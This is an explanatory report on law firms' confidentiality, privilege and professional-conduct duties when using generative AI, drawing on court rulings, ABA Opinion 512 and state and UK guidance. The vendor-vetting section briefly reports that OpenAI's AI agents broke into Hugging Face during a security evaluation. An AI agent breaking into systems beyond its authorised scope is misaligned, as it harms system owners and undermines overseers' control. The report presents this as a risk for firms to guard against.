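Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes the protective order in *Morgan*, which limited how the parties could use each other's confidential documents. The court barred the parties from entering those documents into an AI service unless the contract prohibited the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. The contract also had to prohibit the provider from sharing inputs unless sharing was essential to the service and the receiving company accepted equivalent duties. Finally, it had to let the party delete the documents on request.

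In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas court went further and kept all documents produced in the case out of public AI tools, even those not marked confidential, but allowed closed tools. Neither court decided what waives privilege, but a firm whose contract satisfies *Morgan* could argue that it took the precautions a federal judge thought sufficient for confidential evidence.

A December ruling shows how hard it can be to prove that a provider deletes data. Alan Tillman was representing himself in a trademark suit brought by Airbnb. The protective order required him to certify several safeguards in writing before he submitted Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool, including that he could delete them from it. He kept the files on his own drive and gave Codex access to the folder. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that he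 was using a ChatGPT account at the Business level or above.

Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing, but on 2 December 2026 Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them. Tillman had acknowledged that he could not "independently certify" how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. The court barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

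The ruling interprets one protective order and does not concern privilege. It still matters to firms that use Astra for Law in Codex, because they may want to argue that a client's files never left their own computers. That argument is unlikely to do better against a claim of waiver, since OpenAI's model has to receive the text to analyse it.

The firm will also need to prove which terms applied on the day of the conversation. Rakoff quoted an archived version of Anthropic's policy from February 2025. If the shareholders challenge a chat from October 2026 in a hearing two years later, OpenAI's website at the time of the hearing won't show what the company promised in 2026. The firm should keep dated copies of its contract, OpenAI's policies and its own workspace settings.

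Those copies will help with the privilege log, a party's list describing the documents it is withholding. For an AI conversation, Debevoise & Plimpton suggest listing the basis for the privilege, the expectation of confidentiality, and whether the conversation reflects a lawyer's advice or work that counsel directed. For the pasted email, the firm could write that an associate used a confidential enterprise service to prepare legal advice that the chief executive had requested. It should not write "zero data retention", because the associate was using ChatGPT Enterprise.

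## Professional-conduct duties and client consent

The rules of professional conduct applied as soon as the associate uploaded the board paper. A disciplinary authority can act on a breach even if no court or opponent ever sees her chat about it. The firm has to work out whether it may put the bidder's information into Astra for Law, and whether it has to ask the bidder first.

State courts enforce their own versions of the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules. *Do Androids Dream of Billable Hours?* (Leong, 2026) lists bar bodies in 17 states and the District of Columbia that have issued guidance on AI. All of them apply the existing rules to AI.

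### The duties behind an upload

| Model Rule | Duty | What it means for the board paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, confidentiality | Do not reveal client information without authority, and make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access | Find out who could see the paper after the upload |
| 1.1, competence | Understand the benefits and risks of the technology | Know that ChatGPT Enterprise stores chats |
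| 1.4, communication | Consult the client about how the firm will pursue its objectives, and answer its reasonable questions | Tell the bidder about uses of AI that would matter to it |
| 5.1 and 5.3, supervision | Make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers, staff and outside suppliers act consistently with the lawyers' duties | Give the associate clear rules, and check OpenAI before relying on it |

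Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to a client's representation unless the client gives informed consent, the work impliedly authorises the disclosure, or a listed exception applies. It also requires the lawyer to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access. A leak does not breach this requirement if the lawyer's precautions were reasonable.

The official comments list four factors for deciding what is reasonable: how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without further safeguards, what those safeguards would cost, and how much they would interfere with the work. The upload looks hard to justify on these factors, because the board paper was extremely sensitive and the associate could have left it out without affecting the work. The offer letter needed only the opening price. Uploading a supply contract from the data room is easier to justify,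 since the model can't analyse a contract it hasn't received.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024. It remains the main national guidance, and the ABA does not appear to have revised it as of early December 2026. ABA opinions are persuasive but do not bind state bars or courts, as Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* points out.

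Before entering client information into a tool, a lawyer must assess the risk that people outside the firm will get access to the information, and the risk that people inside the firm will use it without realising that it came from another client. These risks depend on the client, the matter, the task and the tool. At a minimum, lawyers should read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has.

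The committee requires informed consent before a lawyer puts client information into a "self-learning" tool, which it loosely describes as one that keeps learning as it takes in more data. Such a tool might absorb one client's facts and repeat them to a lawyer working for someone else. That lawyer could then pass them to another client or file them in court. The committee saw this risk even in a tool that only one firm uses.

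Tools that train on what users type can reveal that information to others. IARDC cites an experiment in which researchers recovered, word for word, personal details that had appeared in only one document in an early OpenAI model's training data. As a general rule, IARDC tells lawyers not to send confidential information to a tool that may train on it.

*ABA Formal Opinion 512*, a commentary by the legal software company Zuva, calls the self-learning passage the opinion's "most problematic and impactful section". Part of the difficulty is that the committee later writes, in a passage on communication, that clients would need to give informed consent if a lawyer proposes to enter their information into "the GAI tool", without limiting this to tools that learn. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* reads the opinion broadly, as recommending consent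 before lawyers enter client confidences into any generative AI tool.

The narrower reading is probably better. The later passage refers back to the discussion of confidentiality, where the committee tied its consent requirement to self-learning tools. The committee also wrote that telling the client may sometimes be unnecessary, which would make little sense if every prompt containing client information needed consent. But a cautious firm can't rule out the broad reading, particularly if its state bar has adopted it.

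Where the opinion requires consent, a general clause in an engagement letter isn't enough. Suppose the bidder had signed a letter saying that the firm "may use technology, including artificial intelligence, to provide services efficiently". The bidder couldn't have learned from that sentence that the firm would upload a board paper, that OpenAI would keep a copy for months, or that a rival could use the contents against the bidder. Rule 1.0(e) requires a lawyer to explain the risks and alternatives. The committee says the client also needs the lawyer's best judgment about why to use the tool, what kinds of information it will receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool will help.

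The committee objects to boilerplate, not to using an engagement letter, so the letter is still a sensible place for a specific explanation.

A lawyer doesn't need client consent to ask a general question, because no client information leaves the firm. For example, an associate can ask what Delaware law requires in an offer letter. But if she describes an unnamed bidder with an opening price of $32 and a ceiling of $40, anyone following the target company's shares may still be able to identify the deal. The comments to Rule 1.6 permit hypotheticals only where there is no reasonable likelihood that a listener could work out the client or the situation.

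### State guidance and where it differs

Some states ask for more than the ABA does. West Virginia requires written informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential data into a generative AI tool, which Leong describes as markedly stricter than the national trend. Florida's Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, recommends informed consent if using a third party's tool would disclose confidential information. North Carolina's more permissive 2024 opinion lets a lawyer use an outside AI service once the lawyer is satisfied that it is secure enough to meet the duty of confidentiality.

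A firm with offices in several states can't comply with all of these rules by following the most convenient one. A lawyer admitted in West Virginia who joins the bidder's team may need the client's signed consent, even if the New York partners think it unnecessary. Applying the strictest relevant rule to the whole matter is simpler.

Older guidance can be hard to apply to a product like ChatGPT Enterprise. According to NY Daily Record (2024), the New York City Bar's ethics committee distinguished "closed systems", made up of a firm's own protected databases, from systems like ChatGPT that share what users enter with third parties. ChatGPT Enterprise fits neither category. Paying for the service doesn't make it closed, because the firm's text still goes to another company's servers, but a contract restricts what that company may do with the text.

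IARDC's guide for Illinois lawyers covers the technology in more detail. IARDC considers zero data retention the ideal and warns that business tools without it may be inappropriate for sensitive personal information, especially without informed consent. Under IARDC's definition, which differs from OpenAI's, the model itself never keeps the lawyer's information, and the provider permanently removes it from its servers immediately after the lawyer deletes it from the screen. ChatGPT Enterprise would not meet that definition, because OpenAI may take 30 days to erase a deleted chat. Because the warning concerns sensitive personal information, it applies more directly to the personnel records in the manufacturer's data room than to the price in the board paper.

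Daily Journal's *New guidance proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* describes a proposed comment to California's confidentiality rule. Under the comment, a lawyer would "reveal" information by exposing it to an AI tool where there is a material risk that someone may access, retain or use it in a way that conflicts with the lawyer's duties. OpenAI's controls would therefore affect whether a lawyer had revealed information. A lawyer who used a consumer account that trains on chats probably would have done so, while one who used an API project with zero retention would have a good argument that no material risk existed.

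Guidance in 2026 also addresses AI agents and what lawyers should tell clients about them. California's guidance now covers agents under competence. The New York State Bar Association has separate guidelines on client disclosure and consent, on supervising vendors and automated systems, and on AI with authority to act. Under Alabama's formal opinion, lawyers should be open with clients about their use of AI so that they don't inflate bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

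The Florida Bar has proposed an advisory opinion under which lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). Under the proposal, lawyers should also warn clients that chats they have on their own with an outside AI service may not be privileged. Agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

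The proposal gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar by reading email, notifying people about meetings and drafting agendas. On the bidder's matter, such an agent could disclose the bid by sending an outside adviser an agenda that names the manufacturer. A Florida Bar committee is due to vote on the proposal in the week of 7 December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in spring 2027.

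These differences are one reason to want a common rule. In August 2026, a New York City Bar committee called for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Even if the ABA agreed, each state would still have to adopt the change.

### Whether strong controls make consent unnecessary

A managing partner might prefer not to ask clients for consent. The partner could argue that Opinion 512 requires consent for tools that learn from what lawyers type, and that OpenAI doesn't train on the firm's data. Under zero data retention, OpenAI also keeps no copy that could leak. If nobody at OpenAI reads the text either, the partner could conclude that no outsider learns the client's secret, and that the firm no more needs consent than it does when it saves a file on a cloud server.

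The argument that client consent is unnecessary assumes that the opinion's consent requirement doesn't cover tools that don't train on client text. It also assumes that sending text to software where nobody reads it either reveals nothing or has the client's implied authorisation. For the argument to hold, OpenAI's controls must also work as described, and nothing else in the rules or the client's own terms can require permission.

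The argument is much better suited to the firm's own data-room reviewer, if the firm builds it on eligible API endpoints. It doesn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, because zero retention is unavailable there and OpenAI's promise about human review has exceptions.

The committee was worried that one client's information could appear in work for another. A promise not to train stops OpenAI from adjusting the model with the bidder's text, but information can still carry over through ChatGPT's memory or a shared custom GPT. A disciplinary panel could reasonably treat a workspace with these features as self-learning under the opinion, even if the model's parameters don't change. The concern would not apply to the data-room reviewer if it kept no memory between matters and searched only the bidder's files.

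The partner's stronger argument is implied authority. Clients know that their lawyers use email, online storage and document-review companies, and few expect a letter about each. Under the comments to Rule 1.6, lawyers have implied authority to make disclosures appropriate to carrying out the representation. The comments to Rule 5.3 mention online storage as an outside service that lawyers may use with reasonable care.

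However, the ABA's Formal Opinion 08-451, on outsourcing, says in 2008 that implied authority does not extend to outsiders whom the firm can't effectively supervise. OpenAI is like a storage company in that its service is automated and under contract, and like an outsourced analyst in that it produces work from the client's facts. The client's instructions and special circumstances also limit implied authority. An unannounced takeover could well be a special circumstance, since the bidder has probably told only those of its own staff who needed to know.

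Confidentiality controls do not affect a lawyer's duty to **consult the client about means**. Suppose the firm asks Astra for Law to estimate the chance that the former shareholders will win, and the partner relies on the estimate in advising the bidder to settle. Under Opinion 512 the firm should tell the client, even if OpenAI deleted the prompt a second later, because the output influences a significant decision. The bidder would want to know whether the advice rests on the partner's judgment or the model's output.

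A firm may often satisfy its duty to consult a client by explaining what it plans to do, without asking for consent. It must answer truthfully if the client asks whether it used AI, and it must tell the client without being asked if AI affects the fee. If a draft that used to take ten hours now takes two, the firm can't bill for ten.

A client can use its guidelines, often called outside-counsel guidelines, to require more protection than Rule 1.6 does. If they forbid AI, they bind the firm even if it could show that its tool is perfectly safe. A firm that ignores them breaks its agreement with the client and exceeds its authority to disclose client information. It risks discipline and the loss of its fee and the client.

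The partner's argument holds in a fairly narrow case, where the client has given no instructions, the task is ordinary, the API tool is properly configured, and the state follows the narrower reading of Opinion 512. In that case the firm probably doesn't need consent, though it should usually tell the client about the tool anyway. The argument fails in West Virginia and is doubtful for sensitive material in ChatGPT Enterprise.

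One drawback of seeking consent for every use of AI is that a firm with 3,000 matters would soon write a standard form, and clients would sign it without reading it. Consent is more valuable if the firm asks about the uses a client might refuse.

### A client that says nothing about AI

The bidder had not mentioned AI when the associate uploaded the board paper. The firm can't treat that as agreement, because under the comments to Rule 1.0 a lawyer generally may not infer informed consent from silence. The firm has to rely on implied authority or ask the bidder for consent.

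In many states, implied authority may be enough for routine work on the offer letter that uses information the letter itself will disclose. The firm would have a weaker case for relying on implied authority with the board paper, because the paper shows the bidder's highest price, OpenAI stores the paper, and the factory buyer's team uses the same workspace. The firm should have asked the bidder first, and the bidder would very likely have told it to leave the paper out.

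Once a partner discovers the upload, the firm should first find every copy, including any in the Library or a shared project, and remove it unless the firm has a duty to preserve evidence. It should then consider whether to tell the client. ABA Formal Opinion 481 requires a lawyer to tell a current client about a material error, meaning one that is reasonably likely to harm the client or that would reasonably lead the client to consider ending the relationship. An upload to a contracted service that nobody else opened may not meet that standard, but one that let the factory buyer's team see the price clearly would.

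### A client that bans AI

Suppose the factory buyer's guidelines bar counsel from using generative AI on its matters without prior written approval. The firm then may not use Astra for Law for that client's work, even through the API under zero retention. If the firm thinks the ban is irrational, its remedy is to ask the client for an exception.

The scope of the ban is harder to determine. It covers "our matters", not only "our information", so it probably forbids a lawyer from asking an AI tool even a general question about Delaware law for this client. It might also cover AI summaries in a legal research database, or a search feature added in the last update to the firm's document system. The firm should list the tools it uses and ask the client which ones it meant. The firm also has to pass the ban on to anyone it hires for the matter, such as an expert or a contract lawyer.

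A client's ban on the reviewer can slow the work, and the firm should tell the client so before billing. In its request for consent, the firm might explain that two associates would need a week to read the factory's 300 leases, while the reviewer could find the relevant clauses in a day under conditions the client can inspect. If the client still refuses, the associates read the leases themselves.

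If someone breaks the client's ban by mistake, the firm will probably have to tell the client. The client cared enough to write the rule, so it might well consider changing firms over the breach, which suggests that the breach is a material error under Opinion 481.

### A client that permits AI only with zero retention

Suppose that, before the manufacturer opens its data room, the bidder's general counsel sends new guidelines that allow AI "only with zero data retention". The firm then has to stop using Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise on the bidder's work. Shortening the workspace's retention period wouldn't satisfy the condition. The firm should also tell the general counsel about material already in the workspace, since the bidder may assume there is none.

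Of the two designs for the data-room reviewer, only the one that keeps the documents on the firm's own server can comply.

The general counsel could have meant several things by "zero". OpenAI's setting permits some brief storage, such as the prompt cache. A lawyer who had read IARDC's guide might define the term differently, and a client might expect the firm itself to keep no log. The firm should therefore reply with a description of what "zero" covers and ask the client to confirm it. For example, it could write that OpenAI will not keep prompts or answers in its logs, that the firm has turned off caching and background jobs, that the exception for suspected child abuse images remains, and that the firm will keep the questions and answers in the client's file.

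If OpenAI later stopped applying the firm's zero-retention controls to GPT-6 Astra, the bidder's permission would no longer cover that model, so the firm would have to act on OpenAI's notice before the change took effect.

### What an adequate explanation would tell the client

Returning to the time before the upload, the firm could have written to the bidder along these lines:

> We would like to use ChatGPT Enterprise, an AI service run by OpenAI, to prepare first drafts of your offer documents and check them for inconsistencies. We would upload drafts and public information about the manufacturer, but not board papers or anything that shows the most you would pay. OpenAI will store what we upload. Our settings remove it after 90 days, and OpenAI may take another 30 days to erase it. OpenAI has agreed not to train its models on it. OpenAI's staff do not normally read it, but may do so to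 fix a fault, recover a conversation with our permission, or comply with the law. A court could order OpenAI to produce it, and the law on privilege for AI services is unsettled. If news of the offer got out early, the manufacturer's share price could rise or a rival could bid. Other teams at this firm use the same service, so we will keep your material in a project that only your team can open. A lawyer will check everything the service produces. If you would rather we did not use it, we will draft the documents ourselves, which we expect to take an associate about six more hours. You can change your mind later. We will ask again before we use another AI service or upload more sensitive material.

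The six-hour figure is invented, and the firm would have to check each statement about OpenAI against its own contract. The letter is adequate because the bidder could use it to make a decision. It identifies the documents, explains how a leak would hurt this client, and quantifies the effect of refusing. An experienced general counsel might need less explanation, and an individual with no business experience might need a conversation as well as a letter.

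Firms can adapt the sample notice in IARDC's guide for engagement materials or a website. A website notice describes the firm's general practice, but it can't show that a particular client understood and agreed to anything.

Some information belongs to people who aren't clients. The manufacturer's data room includes personnel records, and the bidder may have no right to consent on the employees' behalf to the processing of those records. IARDC suggests asking whether the client has authority to consent for third parties. The bidder's confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer may also limit which advisers and systems can receive the documents, and the bidder's consent wouldn't override that agreement. The firm could remove the personnel records from the reviewer or ask the manufacturer for permission.

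### Vetting the vendor and supervising its use

Rule 5.3 does not expect a law firm to inspect OpenAI's data centres. It requires reasonable efforts, and the comments direct lawyers to the supplier's experience and reputation, the kind of service, the terms that protect client information, and the law where the supplier does the work. Opinion 512 borrows more detailed checks from earlier guidance on outsourcing and cloud services. A firm considering OpenAI, or a vendor that uses its models, should establish that:

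- the contract contains a confidentiality obligation that the firm can enforce, in a court it could realistically use;
- the supplier will tell the firm about a security breach or a legal demand for client information;
- the firm knows what the supplier keeps during the contract and after it ends, and whether the supplier claims any rights in the material;
- any cap on liability bears some relation to the harm a leak could cause.

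IARDC warns that AI tools can keep data in several layers, each with its own retention period, so an answer about the model may not cover the application or its logs. The firm should ask about each layer, record the answers with their dates, and ask again when the terms change. A small firm without a security specialist can still practice competently under Rule 1.1 by asking for an independent auditor's report and paying a consultant to explain it.

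In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that such incidents will increasingly be seen as foreseeable risks that call for reasonable protective measures. Law firms therefore have reason to ask OpenAI whether the agents reached any system holding customer content and what the company has changed since, and to withhold their most sensitive matters until it answers. The break-in does not establish that law firms' files were exposed.

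Sometimes the client chooses the supplier. If the bidder told the firm to work in the bidder's own ChatGPT workspace, the bidder and the firm should agree on who monitors OpenAI's terms and who responds to an alert. Otherwise each may assume the other is handling these tasks.

The firm needs rules under Rule 5.1 that even a tired associate can apply, because vetting OpenAI would not have stopped the associate from uploading the board paper. A rule such as "Do not upload board papers, price limits or settlement limits without a partner's approval" would have told her what to do, while "Use AI responsibly" is too vague to help. Managing lawyers should also train people and check whether they follow the rules. A partner who learns about the upload in time to limit the damage but does nothing can be responsible for the associate's breach.

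Agents need tighter supervision because they can act on a mistake before anyone reads it. Leong lists controls that firms now need: the minimum access required for the task, restrictions on outside actions, human approval before the agent files or sends anything, logging, and a reliable way to shut it down. If an agent drafts the bidder's offer letter, a lawyer should send it.

### Solicitors in England and Wales

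Solicitors have broadly similar duties. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code requires them to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure. Unlike the American rules, the code has no express exception for disclosures impliedly authorised in order to do the client's work. An English firm would instead argue that the client has given implied consent, or that using a supplier bound to secrecy is part of how the firm ordinarily works. Both arguments are weaker for more sensitive information.

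The code also requires solicitors to make sure clients can make informed decisions about how the firm will handle their matter, a duty similar to Rule 1.4. Solicitors remain accountable for the work of people they supervise, and firms must identify and manage material risks to their business. West Virginia requires signed consent for AI, but none of these provisions does.

Data protection law adds duties that most US firms don't face at home. When an English firm sends personal data to a supplier that processes it on the firm's behalf, the UK GDPR requires a contract with specified terms. The firm must also have a legal basis for using the data, tell people about the use unless an exception applies, and protect data that leaves the country. Because OpenAI does not offer processing in the UK, a London firm using the reviewer on the manufacturer's personnel records would have to comply with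 the rules on transfers abroad even under zero retention. The bidder's price ceiling isn't personal data, so only the duty of confidentiality and the firm's contracts would protect it.
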